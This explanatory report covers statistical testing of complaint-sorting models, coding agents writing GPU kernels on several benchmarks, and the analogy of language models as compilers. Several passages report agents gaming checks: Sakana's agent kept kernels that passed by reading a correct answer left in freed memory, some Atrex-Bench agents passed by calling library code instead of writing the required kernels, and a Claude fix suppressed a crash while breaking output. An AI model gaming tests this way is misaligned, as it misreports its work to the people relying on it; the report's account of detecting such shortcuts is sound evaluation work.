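Suppose one model sorts 92% of complaints correctly and another sorts 95%. On a test of 200 complaints, they would get about 184 and 190 right, and a difference of six could easily be due to chance.

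The number of test cases needed depends on how much the results vary from one complaint to the next. For a model with accuracy p, the variance of a single result is p × (1 − p), so for the two models together it is:

0.92 × 0.08 + 0.95 × 0.05 = 0.1211

A common standard is to accept a 5% chance of seeing a difference where none exists, and to want an 80% chance of detecting a real one. The statistical constants for these two requirements are 1.96 and 0.84. If each model gets its own random sample of complaints, the size of each sample is:

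n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × 0.1211 / 0.03² ≈ 1,055

Testing both models on the same complaints requires fewer complaints, because the cases that both get right or both get wrong cancel out. Suppose that only the better model is right on 5% of complaints and only the worse one on 2%. The variance of the difference is then 0.05 + 0.02 − 0.03² = 0.0691, and the same formula gives about 602 complaints. Two people could label them in about ten hours, a small fraction of the work required in 2015, but someone has to know that 200 complaints would be too few.

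Even 602 complaints are too few to measure accuracy precisely in each category. With 60 complaints in a category and an accuracy of 92%, the margin of error is about 7 percentage points. If two experienced employees agree on the label for only 90% of complaints, a gap between 92% and 95% may also reflect whose labels the team used.

Few teams test this carefully. Of the 20 that Pan and colleagues interviewed, 15 had no set of test cases with known answers and relied on methods such as user feedback and comparing two versions in live use. Maddock and colleagues reused comments that a researcher had sorted by hand under the old process as their test cases. They compared the model's answers with the researcher's and revised the descriptions where the two disagreed. Most of the development work went into these revisions.

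### A model that its provider can change

A programming language's definition gives each statement a meaning, which a compiler has to preserve. If a program gives a different answer after a compiler update, either the compiler has a bug or the program relied on something the language leaves open, and an expert can usually establish which. English instructions have no such definition, so if a new model moves complaints about late refunds from "Billing error" to "Delivery", it may not be possible to tell from the instructions alone whether the change is wrong.

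Providers often let customers stay on a particular version of a model, but they eventually retire old versions. Switching to a more accurate model can still cause problems. If the 95% model replaces the 92% model in the example above, it fixes the old model's mistakes on 5% of complaints but makes new mistakes on 2%. At 10,000 complaints a month, that is 200 new mistakes, and if most of them are in one category, the staff who handle that category will only see accuracy fall. One team in Pan and colleagues' study kept old models running beside newer ones because an upgrade could break a system built around the old model's behavior.

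A fixed version is not entirely predictable either. Maddock and colleagues point out that a language model may sort the same comment differently on different occasions. A team used to compilers therefore has to test regularly for some of the behavior that a language definition used to specify.

### Why deployments succeed or fail

MIT's NANDA initiative concluded in 2025 that 95% of generative AI pilots had no measurable financial impact. Some of those pilots may still have been useful, since a pilot can save staff time without affecting a company's accounts. *The Enterprise AI Playbook* (Pereira, Graylin and Brynjolfsson, 2026) covers 51 successful deployments at 41 organisations, 61% of which followed an earlier failed attempt. When the researchers asked what had been hardest to fix, 77% of the answers concerned data quality, redesigning work processes or persuading people to change how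 they worked. In 42% of the deployments, a different model would have worked just as well.

One of their cases is a logistics company where seven employees did nothing but process invoices for trailer repairs, more than 100,000 a year. Repair shops sent these by email or fax, and some phoned them in. Before AI could help, the company had to clear out its 750 invoice templates, which were mostly repetitive and which nobody had ever reviewed. Employees who knew the work then checked thousands of the system's results and explained each mistake, on top of their normal jobs.

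The executives and project leaders Pereira and colleagues interviewed consistently called the technology the easiest part. The engineers and other practitioners in Pan and colleagues' survey would probably disagree. Of these respondents, 38% named technical performance, which includes reliability, as their top priority in development, while 17% named compliance and 3% governance. Both groups may be right about their own part of the work. The technology can look easy to an executive because engineers have restricted what it does. In the same survey, 68% of systems took fewer than ten steps before a person intervened, and 74% relied on people to check the results.

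Neither study can show how often deployments fail, since both mainly covered systems that had got far enough to be worth studying. Their evidence also dates from between April 2025 and February 2026. Models have become more reliable since then, but that is less likely to help where a company's categories are unclear or its staff are reluctant to use a new system.

Automation can also reduce the knowledge it depends on. Maddock and colleagues note that researchers often learned about their users by sorting comments themselves. A team whose model sorts every complaint needs to set aside time to read some, or it will gradually lose the ability to write good categories and notice when the model misclassifies a complaint.

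## AI agents that write GPU code

Coding agents now work on problems that compilers could not solve, the same ones faced by the specialists who wrote cuBLAS, FlashAttention and DeepSeek's communication code. In one set of October 2026 tests, the best agent wrote faster kernels than experts had, and Anthropic used an agent to move part of a model to AMD's chips in about three days. But in a July 2026 test, the best agent reached only about a tenth of the speed the hardware allowed. These results differ largely because of the age of the models, the language they had to write in and the help they got from people.

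### How an agent writes a kernel

An agent starts with a PyTorch program that defines the correct output and tries to write a kernel that produces the same output faster. It compiles a first version, runs it on test inputs and compares the results with PyTorch's. If they match, the agent times the kernel and runs a profiler, which measures how the GPU spends its time and how much of the memory bandwidth the kernel uses. It then revises the code and repeats the process, keeping the fastest correct version.

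Feedback from testing makes a large difference. *KernelGenBench* (Zang, Tao and colleagues, 2026) tested language models on writing 210 operations in Triton. Claude Opus 4.6 got 41% of them right in a single attempt without feedback, and 57% with five separate attempts. When it could test and revise its code for up to 30 minutes per operation, it got 87%.

Fifty of the operations were cuBLAS routines. The agent wrote correct versions of 94% of them, but on average these ran at only half the speed of Nvidia's own.

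Agents designed specifically for kernel work used about five million tokens for each operation they got right. The whole study used over 15 billion tokens and cost about $20,000. At that average price per token, a correct kernel cost about $7, which an expert on $500,000 a year earns in under two minutes of work. The $7 doesn't include the cost of the GPUs for testing or the people who built the tests.

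### KernelBench and the AI CUDA Engineer

Most tests of kernel-writing agents follow the pattern of KernelBench, which Stanford researchers released in early 2025. It has 250 PyTorch programs, from single operations to complete networks, and a model has to replace PyTorch's operations with its own kernels. At the time, the best models matched PyTorch's speed on fewer than 20% of the programs.

In February 2025, the Tokyo start-up Sakana AI announced an agent called the AI CUDA Engineer. The company reported that the agent's kernels for common operations ran 10 to 100 times as fast as PyTorch. Outside programmers soon found that one kernel, reported to be more than 100 times as fast, was slower than PyTorch.

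The fault was in the program that evaluated the kernels. It computed the correct answer with PyTorch and then freed the memory holding it, which does not erase the contents. When a kernel allocated memory for its own result, it could get the same block with the correct answer still in it. A kernel could then skip most of the work and pass the test in almost no time.

This required no intent to cheat. The agent generated many kernels and kept the highest-scoring ones, and a kernel that skips the work runs faster than one that does it. Sakana apologised, tightened its checks and withdrew its largest claims. Later that year, its researchers released a stricter benchmark.

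Researchers now expect agents to find shortcuts, so they test for them. Zang and colleagues scan the code for forbidden calls, such as a call to PyTorch's own version of the operation. They also run each program twice, the second time with the kernel replaced by an empty function. If the output is the same, the kernel did not produce it. This second test would probably have exposed the AI CUDA Engineer's trick. On Nvidia's chips, they also use a profiler to confirm that a Triton kernel ran. In the tests without feedback, the checks caught 13 shortcuts among the single attempts and 30 among the sets of five.

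### Thirty operations from Alibaba's servers

Researchers chose the programs in KernelBench, so success on them doesn't show that an agent could do a specialist's job. In *Are LLM-Generated GPU Kernels Production-Ready?* (July 2026), Yang, Wang and colleagues introduced Atrex-Bench, a benchmark whose problems come from real traffic. They recorded the kernels running on Alibaba clusters with more than 10,000 accelerators, and selected 30 operations in 440 combinations of sizes.

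An operation's score is the share of the roofline speed that the agent's kernel reaches. Each operation is weighted by its share of GPU time at Alibaba, and one form of attention counts for 36%. An agent that reached the roofline on the other 29 operations but failed on this one would score 64%.

All six agents had to write in FlyDSL, an AMD kernel language that hardly appears in the models' training text. Their kernels ran on a non-Nvidia chip that the researchers do not name.

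| Model | Correct results | GPU time spent in FlyDSL kernels | Weighted share of roofline | Median speed relative to Alibaba's kernels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 91.1% | 71.6% | 10.7% | 0.85× |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 92.0% | 78.5% | 5.9% | 0.99× |
| Qwen3.7-Max | 84.8% | 43.8% | 4.7% | 0.19× |
| Kimi-K2.6 | 81.5% | 40.1% | 4.3% | 0.33× |
| GLM-5.1 | 46.2% | 38.6% | 1.5% | 0.33× |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 62.3% | 36.4% | 1.2% | 0.12× |

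In the last two columns, Claude roughly matched Alibaba's own kernels on a typical operation but reached only 5.9% of the roofline. One reason for the difference is that Alibaba's kernels also fall short of the roofline. On one attention problem, the hand-tuned kernel from AMD's AITER library reached about 36% of the roofline.

The other reason is that the median counts all operations equally, while the weighted score depends mostly on a few that do a great deal of arithmetic. Claude's median was 20.7% of the roofline on operations that mainly move data, but 0.9% on those limited by arithmetic, where even GPT-5.5 reached only 7.4%. To run fast, arithmetic-limited kernels have to keep the tensor cores constantly supplied with data, and human specialists have put most of their effort into this problem since FlashAttention.

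Some agents passed the correctness test without writing a kernel in FlyDSL. Qwen3.7-Max was fully correct on 23 operations, but FlyDSL kernels did most of the computation in only 11 of them. For attention, agents called PyTorch's one-line function `scaled_dot_product_attention`, and for matrix multiplication they called a finished kernel from AITER. These programs do calculate the answer, unlike the AI CUDA Engineer's trick, and a programmer with a deadline might sensibly write the same thing. But companies hire kernel specialists for cases where no good kernel exists, and in those cases relying on existing code is slow or impossible.

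Wrong answers could also be hard to notice. In 257 of the 683 cases where an agent failed, the kernel ran normally and returned an array of the right size but with the wrong numbers.

### Adding a profiler and expert notes

Yang and colleagues thought the models lacked knowledge of GPUs more than they lacked programming ability. They built a second system, Atrex-Kernel-Agent, around the same models, and gave it 298 example kernels and 244 documents on optimisation techniques, known pitfalls and chip specifications.

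The system also makes the agent work more methodically. Before each change, the agent has to profile the kernel, identify its bottleneck, look up a remedy and write down a plan. It may change only one kind of thing at a time, such as the tile size or the memory layout, so that the cause of any improvement is clear. If the agent runs out of ideas, the system hides some of the records of earlier attempts and starts a fresh agent from the best kernel so far. Otherwise the agent might not retry an idea that failed early on but could work later.

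The researchers tested this on three operations. The figures give the speed relative to the kernel Alibaba was using:

| Operation | Qwen3.7-Max alone | With the system | Claude Opus 4.7 alone | With the system |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attention over a whole text | 0.17× | 1.11× | 0.78× | 1.17× |
| Attention while generating text | 0.10× | 1.06× | 0.71× | 1.27× |
| Gated delta recurrence | 0.03× | 1.20× | 0.04× | 1.31× |

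All six kernels outperformed the production versions. The production kernel for attention during text generation was hand-written assembly. In its version, Qwen's agent divided the stored tokens among the chip's processors and combined their partial results with a running softmax, as FlashAttention does.

The gated delta recurrence, which carries a running summary of the text from one chunk to the next, improved most. By itself, Qwen combined PyTorch operations that took 2.8 milliseconds. With the system's help, it wrote a custom kernel, enlarged the tiles until they filled the fast memory, fetched data earlier, and rearranged the data so that threads would not wait for the same part of memory. This kernel took 0.079 milliseconds, compared with 0.095 for Alibaba's version.

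However, the agent started by adapting a FlyDSL kernel for the same operation, which came from AITER and was already in the library. The researchers also tested only one size of each operation and timed each kernel once. The first attention test used 72 numbers per head, an awkward size that the general-purpose AITER kernel handled poorly. A specialist optimizing for only that size might also have beaten AITER.

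### Why agents did better in other tests

In 2026, an entry that an agent had written for Databricks, a data and AI software company, reached the top of Nvidia's SOL-ExecBench. "SOL" stands for speed of light, Nvidia's name for the fastest time the hardware allows. A first place there is compatible with 10.7% on Atrex-Bench, partly because the two benchmarks use different scales. If r is the shortest possible time, b the time of a baseline kernel and t the time of the new kernel, the SOL score is:

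(b − r) / (t + b − 2r)

Suppose the shortest possible time is 1 ms and the baseline takes 4 ms. A new kernel that also takes 4 ms scores 0.5 on Nvidia's scale and 0.25 on Alibaba's Atrex-Bench. A kernel that takes 2 ms scores 0.75 on Nvidia's scale and 0.5 on Atrex-Bench.

The conditions also differ, because a company competing for first place can adapt its agent to the contest and submit its best work, while Yang and colleagues gave every model the same instructions and an unfamiliar language. An entry can also win first place without beating the best kernel an expert could write.

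Li, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *D2K-BENCH*, made that comparison in October. They chose 26 tasks for which experts had written kernels for Nvidia's B200, in projects such as vLLM, SGLang and FlashAttention. Five models wrote their own versions in Triton, with up to 350 turns of writing, testing and profiling per task. In a second run, they also received a description of the expert's design, though not the code. Three of the models solved every task both times. Their average speeds relative to the experts' kernels follow from the published scores:

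| Model | Without guidance | With guidance |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 115% | 143% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 59% | 99% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 56% | 86% |

Without any guidance, GPT-6 Astra beat the experts by an average of 15%. Code from GPT-5.6 Sol, an older OpenAI model, ran at little more than half the speed of the experts' code on the same tasks. So the newer model accounts for a large part of the improvement since Atrex-Bench, where GPT-5.5 did best. OpenAI has since released GPT-6.2 Astra.

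Two other differences helped the agents. Triton is much more common than FlyDSL in the code that models learn from. The agents could also tune their kernels for the roughly three configurations in each task, whereas the experts had written theirs for all of the library's users.

Agents that write good kernels for Nvidia's chips do not always do so for other chips. Zang and colleagues tested agents on six kinds of chip, using 110 PyTorch operations. The accuracy of one agent, AutoKernel, fell from 87% on Nvidia's chips to 25% on chips from Iluvatar CoreX, a Chinese manufacturer. Both sets of kernels were in Triton, so the choice of language does not explain the drop. Small chipmakers need cheap kernels most, because few specialists know their hardware, but for the same reason agents have few examples to learn from.

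### Claude's move to AMD

AMD's chips have less software than Nvidia's but far more than Iluvatar's. The best-known case of an agent doing this work inside a company is Anthropic's weekend port to AMD, which Tom Brown, Anthropic's head of compute, described at an AMD event in July 2026. The team had expected a big project, but according to 李, in *一周末打通AMD全套适配*, one engineer set Claude to work on a single rack of AMD's MI355X chips and left it running. By Monday the engineer had a chart showing that the speed of Anthropic's leading model had kept rising all weekend.

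Anthropic gave investors more detail in November, ahead of its IPO, as 快科技's *NVIDIA护城河被挖！AI自己适配AMD显卡* (2026) reports. Anthropic said Claude Mythos Preview took about three days to bring one of its internal models to a usable speed on the MI355X, porting or writing nearly 100% of the kernels with little human intervention. The company said such work usually takes 6 to 12 months, often with dozens of engineers. On those figures, the agent was 60 to 120 times faster.

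A note in the presentation limits the claim to prompt processing, the stage in which a model reads the user's text. Generating the answer, one token at a time, depends more on memory speed and needs different kernels. Anthropic's figures do not cover that stage, training, or all the optimisations a finished system would need. They also don't show how close "usable" performance was to the chip's limit. The 6 to 12 months is the usual time for adopting a new kind of chip, not a measurement of how long people would have taken on prompt processing alone.

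Both companies had reasons to publicise the result. *AMD to supply Anthropic with 2 gigawatts of Instinct MI450 GPUs* (James, 2026) reported in July that AMD would also invest up to $5 billion in Anthropic. A company that can switch chips easily has more bargaining power with Nvidia, whose profits depend partly on how hard it is to leave CUDA.

Downing (2026), in *Anthropic says Claude Mythos slashed software work to onboard AMD GPUs*, saw a threat to Nvidia, since CUDA matters less if AI can write the code that ties models to its chips. 快科技 was more cautious, noting that CUDA still has mature tools and that a single port of limited scope can't show whether Nvidia is threatened. But even a partial port may let a company find out in days, rather than months, whether another chip suits its model, and then decide whether to pay for the rest of the port.

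Part of the explanation may be that AMD's compiler and most of its kernels are open source, which Shan and colleagues think makes AMD well placed for work with agents. An agent can read this code to see how an existing kernel works or why its own fails to compile. Much of Nvidia's best code is in closed libraries, which an agent can call but cannot read.

*Architecting for Hardware Diversity* (Zhang, Rahman and colleagues, 2026) describes a project on a different scale, in which Meta adapted its training systems to AMD chips. Meta uses Nvidia's GPUs, AMD's GPUs and its own MTIA chips to save money and avoid depending on one supplier, but much of its earlier work was specific to Nvidia. People led the project, and the paper has 58 authors. Training a large model involves the backward pass, the optimiser and communication among thousands of chips, so a mistake in one part may only show up when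 all of them run together. The two projects are too different for their speeds to be compared, but they suggest that agents are so far most useful for writing single kernels, which they can test in seconds. A fault in a large training run may appear only after days on thousands of GPUs.

### A shortage of machines for testing

An agent that writes kernels needs a GPU to run them on, usually one it doesn't share, because other programs would distort the timings. GPU access has become a bottleneck at AMD. Shan and colleagues report that its engineers' main complaint in July 2026 was a lack of stable groups of GPUs for development and automatic tests.

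The shortage was worst for software that spreads a model over several servers. An engineer working on it can now run dozens of agents at once, each of which needs hardware and may start more agents. An engineer running 24 agents, each using two servers of eight GPUs, needs 384 GPUs. AMD was due to add 2,000 MI355Xs that month, enough for five such engineers, and another 6,000 GPUs later in the year. Shan and colleagues estimated that even then AMD would have less than a tenth of the stable capacity that Nvidia gives its own developers.

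Testing can also cost more than running the agent. At September's H100 price of $3.28 per GPU per hour, two servers with 16 GPUs in total cost about $52 an hour, while the agent uses about $7 in tokens to write a simple kernel.

The shortage affects testing code as well as writing it. Changes to vLLM have to pass gating tests before they can become part of the program. AMD's vLLM team had been working towards at least 90% as many of these tests as Nvidia's chips have, but lost ground when managers moved its machines to other uses. AMD's next chip, the MI455X, will make this harder because it has a different instruction set, so the company has to test its software on both generations. Simulators could replace some of the hardware, and Shan and colleagues recommend them for software that runs on several servers.

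A company with few GPUs therefore gains less from agents than one with many, even if both use the same model. It also has to choose between giving those GPUs to agents and giving them to customers.

### What experts still supply

In Li and colleagues' test, GPT-6 Astra's code was already faster than the experts', but giving the model a description of their designs made its code another 24% faster. One task came from Muon, a method for training neural networks, in which the program transforms a matrix of 4,096 by 11,008 numbers in five steps. At each step, the obvious program multiplies the large matrix by its transpose to get a smaller square matrix, then multiplies the large matrix by a formula based on the smaller one, so ten multiplications involve the large matrix. The experts had realised that the program could do most of the work on the small matrices and combine them before applying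 them to the large one, just as multiplying a long list of numbers by 30 is quicker than multiplying it by 2, then by 3, then by 5. Their version needs only four multiplications involving the large matrix.

Most of GPT-6 Astra's gain came from mathematical ideas like this one. Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.6 Sol also benefited from advice on how to use the hardware, such as how to divide jobs among warps. If newer models continue in this direction, an expert's knowledge of a particular GPU will help an agent less than an insight into the calculation. But models can suggest such insights too. In a separate run, Li and colleagues asked the models to propose designs without help. Another language model scored the proposals against criteria drawn from the experts' designs, and GPT-6 Astra's averaged 73 out of 100.

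Expert code is hard to learn from because it shows which optimisations the programmer used but not when each one is safe. *KLINEAGE* (Zhang, Yu and colleagues, 2026) recovers this information by removing one optimisation at a time from an expert's kernel, checking that the simpler version still works, and writing a note of the conditions under which the optimisation can be put back. For example, a program can load several numbers at once only if they are aligned in memory and it handles any left over at the end. The system extracted 52 such notes from five kernels for Nvidia's H100, at a cost of $131.

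An agent given notes of this kind rewrote the five operations for each of two Nvidia GPUs, and its kernels were on average 12% faster than the reference versions. An agent given the experts' source code instead of notes picked up individual techniques but failed to combine them, and its kernels ran up to 105 times slower. The notes also helped with five new operations they did not come from. On the H100, the agent with notes wrote kernels for these that were 1.73 times as fast as those of the agent with only the source code.

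Agents can write notes for each other, but these are less reliable. In Chen, Liu and colleagues' *MetaKernelBench* (2026), an agent tried to write a kernel in one language and noted what it had learned. A fresh copy of the same model then used the notes to solve the same problem in another language. Depending on the model and the direction, the notes worsened 16% to 45% of the results. They usually helped if the first agent had done better than the second did without notes, and usually hurt if it had done worse. For most of the models, harmful notes were more likely than helpful ones to rule out an approach without good evidence. Someone who knows the subject can spot such advice before an agent follows it.

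People also decide what the agent should aim for. Yang and colleagues had to work out which operations used the most GPU time before they could measure progress on them. Without that breakdown, an agent could spend days perfecting a normalisation step that accounts for 2.5% of GPU time.

Atrex-Bench accepts a number from a kernel if it differs from PyTorch's by no more than 5% plus 0.01, so if the correct answer is 1.00, anything from 0.94 to 1.06 passes. That may be harmless in one step of a model that sorts complaints, but DeepSeek's engineers redesigned their kernels because of errors of less than 2%. An agent that searches for speed has an incentive to use all the error its test allows. So before a faster kernel goes into service, someone has to check that the whole model still gives good answers, and reject the kernel if it doesn't.

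## Language models as compilers for plain English

In the newest version of the compiler analogy, people describe what they want in English and a language model writes the program. The agents that write GPU code start from a PyTorch program that defines the right answer exactly, but here the model has no such program. If the analogy holds, people will need to read the resulting Python or C++ no more often than FORTRAN's users read machine code.

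Haldar's *LLMs are compilers* argued around early 2023 that the prompt is the new source code and that languages such as Python are what the compiler produces. The evidence was modest by today's standards. The coding assistant Copilot solved half of a set of introductory exercises from their descriptions alone, and 80% after someone reworded the descriptions of the ones it had failed. But its users already treated it rather like a compiler. When the code was wrong, they tended to change the prompt or write the code themselves instead of debugging the model's code.

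Dash (2026), in *Coding agents as the new compilers*, recalls that older programmers used to read the assembly code their compilers produced, until they learned to trust it. Dash expects the same to happen with generated code and describes teams that no longer write code themselves. They write specifications, give the agents enough context, and rely on automated tests and on human tests for which a named person is responsible. Skill in writing elegant Python would then survive for unusual jobs, as skill in assembly did.

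The history of FORTRAN supports part of this case. Programmers doubted that a compiler could match their code, and most of them changed their minds once it did. The objection that language models make too many mistakes may likewise fade as models improve. Objections that would still apply to a much better model are harder to answer.

### Different code from the same prompt

In *Can chatbots craft correct code?*, the security firm Trail of Bits objects that language models are not deterministic. A compiler may rearrange a program but has to preserve its meaning, whereas a model given the same prompt twice can write two programs that behave differently. Asked to "add error handling", it might catch exceptions one day and return error codes the next.

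In *But LLMs are not deterministic!*, Haldar replies that engineers routinely build reliable systems from unreliable parts, and that programmers can run generated code and test it. How well this works depends mostly on the tests. Suppose a model writes a correct program 90% of the time, and an agent keeps trying until a program passes the tests. If the tests accept every correct program and catch half of the faulty ones, 5.3% of passing programs are faulty. Raising the model's success rate to 95% cuts this to 2.6%. Keeping the original model but catching 99% of the faulty programs cuts it to 0.1%.

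An incident at Trail of Bits shows the difference between weak and strong tests. A developer ran the firm's tool for detecting copied code, and it crashed. Claude blamed a recursive function and rewrote it, which stopped the crash but left the tool producing no output. The crash was actually caused by two files whose names differed only in capitalization, which macOS treats as the same name. Claude's version would have passed a test that checked only for crashes, but it failed the tool's existing tests.

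Ordinary compilers can also produce different code from the same program. PyTorch's compiler, for example, can time several kernels and keep the fastest, so two machines may run different code. Users seldom mind because PyTorch defines what both versions should compute, and variation does harm only when nothing defines the right answer.

### One request, two programs

Consider the request "Write a function that rounds a price to the nearest dollar". Both of these Python functions satisfy it:

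```
def round_a(price):
    return round(price)

def round_b(price):
    return math.floor(price + 0.5)
```

Both functions turn $2.40 into 2 and $2.60 into 3. But $2.50 is halfway between 2 and 3, and the first function returns 2 while the second returns 3. The first uses Python's `round`, which rounds halves to the nearest even number so that errors tend to cancel out over many roundings. The second always rounds halves up. A shop that sold 1,000 items at $2.50 would charge $2,000 with the first function and $3,000 with the second.

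Neither function contains a bug. Python's definition requires `round(2.5)` to be 2, but English has no such definition. Dijkstra made this objection in a late-1970s essay on the foolishness of "natural language programming". He argued that the strictness of formal notation is an advantage because it rules out nonsense that people can hardly avoid in their native language.

Alperen Keles applies the objection to a model that makes no mistakes in the usual sense. Someone who asks it for a note-taking app gets one of a vast number of reasonable apps, and may not notice for months which decisions the model made about storage, errors or security. Compilers also make decisions for programmers, such as where to put data in memory, but the language's definition limits how those decisions can affect the program's behavior.

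People can resolve this kind of ambiguity with tests and specifications, but only if someone thinks of the case. The sentence "round halves up" settles the example, as does a test that $2.50 becomes 3. Of the 10,000 prices from $0.00 to $99.99, the two functions disagree on 50. Ten random test prices would have a 5% chance of including one of these, and 100 would have a 39% chance. A programmer who has dealt with rounding bugs before would try $2.50 first.

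Keles acknowledges that human programmers have always worked from vague requests too. But writing code by hand forces them to make each decision, and they can ask the customer about any they are unsure about. When a model generates the code, people may not notice that there was a decision to make. Keles concludes that "if you can specify, you can build", and expects specification and verification to become the core skill.

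Even a request written in a programming language can leave some behavior unspecified. Trail of Bits had three leading models of late 2025 translate a C function that returns n + 1 into Python, and all three wrote `return n + 1`. Given 2,147,483,647, usually the largest number a C integer can hold, the Python function returns 2,147,483,648. C defines no result for that input, so the C program might return a negative number or crash. Trail of Bits regards the translation as a change of meaning, but strictly the two functions agree wherever C defines a result, and a C compiler is also free to choose what happens where it doesn't. The translation causes trouble only if the rest of the program relies on what one particular compiler did, which can't be determined from the function alone.

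### Repairing the translator

Eline (2026), in *Some Thoughts on the LLMs-as-compilers Analogy*, points out that programmers trust the major compilers even though all of them have bugs. Eline attributes this trust to the compilers' maintainers. When a user reports a bug, they can find the faulty lines, fix them, and add a test that every later version has to pass. But nobody can trace a language model's mistake to particular weights and correct only that mistake.

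Tolmach and Klaus (2026) explain in *The proof is in the spec* that fixing a faulty rule in an ordinary translator corrects every program the rule affected. But if someone fixes a program that a language model wrote, the model is still just as likely to make the same mistake again.

A team can partly make up for this by keeping a test for every fault it has found and running all the tests whenever it changes models. These tests protect only that team's product, whereas a fix to a C compiler protects everyone who uses the compiler. Providers also train new models on the failures of old ones, but a model that is better on average can still fail where its predecessor succeeded, as with the customer complaints.

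Eline does not conclude that programmers should avoid language models, and expects them to write some of the conventional software that people then maintain. The objection does not apply to a model that helps write a compiler, because the compiler's developers can repair the resulting code like any other.

### How much work is left to save

In his 1986 essay *No Silver Bullet*, the computer scientist Fred Brooks argued that each new step up in programming language should help less than the last. He distinguished the difficulties that come from a programmer's tools, such as managing memory by hand, from those inherent in deciding what a program should do and in designing and testing it. High-level languages reduce only the first kind, and the move away from machine code removed most of those, so later languages had less left to remove. *Let's talk about LLMs* applies this argument to generated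 code.

If a tool eliminates a share s of the work, productivity rises by a factor of 1 / (1 − s), so a tenfold gain requires eliminating 90% of the work. By Brooks's rule of thumb, coding takes one sixth of a software project's time, so eliminating it would make a team only 1.2 times as productive. FORTRAN, by comparison, cut the cost of programming and debugging to about a quarter of what it had been. *Let's talk about LLMs* quotes an executive's example of a change that takes 30 minutes to write and then waits five hours for review. If a model writes it in three minutes, the total time falls by 8%, from 330 minutes to 303.

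Faster coding can also create work at later stages. According to 2026 figures from CircleCI, whose service tests and releases software, 29% of attempts to add changes to the main version of a program failed, the worst rate in over five years.

This argument assumes that the tool only writes code. Agents now also test, debug and review it, so they can remove a larger share of the work. Anthropic's port to AMD chips took about three days instead of the usual 6 to 12 months, far more than a tenfold gain. But the original model already defined what the new kernels had to compute, so the engineers did not have to decide what to build. Brooks's limit applies more strongly to a project whose customers are still working out what they want.

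### Replacing Triton's compiler

In September 2026, Costa, Castes and colleagues tested whether a model could do a compiler's job when the source, unlike plain English, has a precise meaning. In *AI as a Compiler*, they bypassed Triton's compiler and had GPT-6 Astra translate Triton kernels directly into PTX, Nvidia's assembly-like language.

The researchers fixed the array sizes, the number of threads and the GPU in advance, so the model only had to write the PTX. Like other kernel-writing agents, it then tested, profiled and revised its code until the budget ran out. The tests used the Triton version's output as the correct answer, and their inputs included numbers chosen to cause overflow and rounding errors. Several subagents independently tried each planned change.

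To check that the model was not just recalling familiar kernels, Costa and colleagues generated random ones of about 150 lines with no recognisable purpose. The model translated all of them correctly. They also tested it on misleading kernels, including one named ReLU whose comments called for a different function, and a matrix multiplication that subtracted the products instead of adding them. Its translation matched the code each time.

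On twelve common kernels and three generations of GPU, the model's code ran at 0.83 to 2.23 times the speed of the code from Triton's compiler, which the researchers had tuned for each GPU. Simple operations such as ReLU came within about 1% of Triton's speed. On ten kernels from recent research papers, the model's code ran at 0.97 to 3.34 times Triton's speed.

The largest gain was on BitDelta, a method that stores each weight as a single bit, b, standing for +1 or −1. Triton's compiled code unpacked the bit, calculated 2b − 1 and converted the result to a 16-bit number. In that format, +1 and −1 differ only in the sign bit, so GPT-6 Astra's code moved the stored bits straight into the sign positions, which let a single instruction produce two weights.

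The researchers ran the convolution test five times on a B200, and the speedup varied from 1.71 to 2.23. The model's output was as unpredictable as Trail of Bits would expect, but every run produced code that passed the tests and was faster than Triton's. The cost also varied. Convolutions and matrix multiplications cost roughly $5 to $12 each, while Triton's compiler takes milliseconds. That is a small sum for a kernel that runs on thousands of GPUs, but too much to spend every time a programmer changes a line.

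Older models were worse substitutes for the compiler. On 16-bit matrix multiplication, GPT-5.4 reached 73% of Triton's speed and GPT-5.6 Sol reached 97%. GPT-6 Astra was the first to match it. But a model that matches Triton may still fall short of experts. Astra's attention kernel ran 1.37 times as fast as Triton's on the B200, while FlashAttention-4 was more than twice as fast as a Triton kernel in its developers' tests, though under different conditions.

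### Proof in place of trust

A machine-checked proof can cover every input, while even good tests cover only some. The proof is written in a formal language, and a small program called a proof checker confirms that each step follows from the ones before.

CompCert is a C compiler with such a proof. Its developers first proved that it translates each C construct correctly, and then that it translates whole programs correctly, since every program consists of these constructs. According to Dafny's *The Cost of Bugs and of Verification* (2025), the proofs take up eight times as many lines as the compiler. Eline notes that when researchers tested C compilers with randomly generated programs, they found many bugs in ordinary optimisers and none in the verified part of CompCert.

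Nobody knows how to prove that a language model always translates correctly, but people can prove properties of each program it writes. Kleppmann (2025) argues in *Prediction* that models are suited to writing these proofs because their mistakes do no harm. If a model writes an invalid proof, a proof checker rejects it and the model tries again. This would give each proved program the kind of guarantee a compiler provides, however unpredictable the model is.

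Costa and colleagues tried a version of this with Volta, a program that can prove two GPU kernels equivalent. Volta follows every thread using symbols in place of numbers, and compares the resulting formulas. It did not support many of the newest GPU instructions, so requiring a proof forced the model to avoid them. These are the speeds on a B200 relative to Triton's compiler, with 16-bit numbers:

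| Kernel | Fastest version that passed the tests | Fastest version that Volta could prove |
|---|---|---|
| ReLU | 1.00× | 1.00× |
| Matrix times vector | 1.15× | 1.15× |
| Matrix multiplication | 1.03× | 0.24× |
| FlashAttention | 1.37× | 0.78× |
| Convolution | 1.35× | 0.77× |

The researchers then extended Volta, which let it verify the model's unrestricted code for ten of the twelve common kernels and six of the ten recent ones. It still could not verify BitDelta, probably because it treats numbers as exact quantities and cannot reason about their sign bits. The extension also added 18,000 lines to the 42,000 that Volta's users already had to trust. The researchers do not claim this code is free of errors, so Volta's proofs offer less assurance than CompCert's.

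Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) describes a much larger effort. In October, Anthropic and the company Theorem announced that Claude had proved security properties of 123 open-source libraries and had found bugs that people had missed for years. Google's OSS-Fuzz project already tested these libraries by feeding them huge numbers of generated inputs. Such tests cannot try every input, because there are 1.8 × 10¹⁹ possible inputs of eight bytes alone, and trying them all at a million per second would take about 585,000 years. The proofs cover 239 of the test programs, for all inputs under 64 megabytes, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026).

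*Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs* (Smith, 2026) reports a total that works out to about 750,000 lines per test program. Nobody has to read the proofs, because the checker verifies them. A verification specialist writing for zkSecurity suspects that reading such proofs is becoming an obsolete skill.

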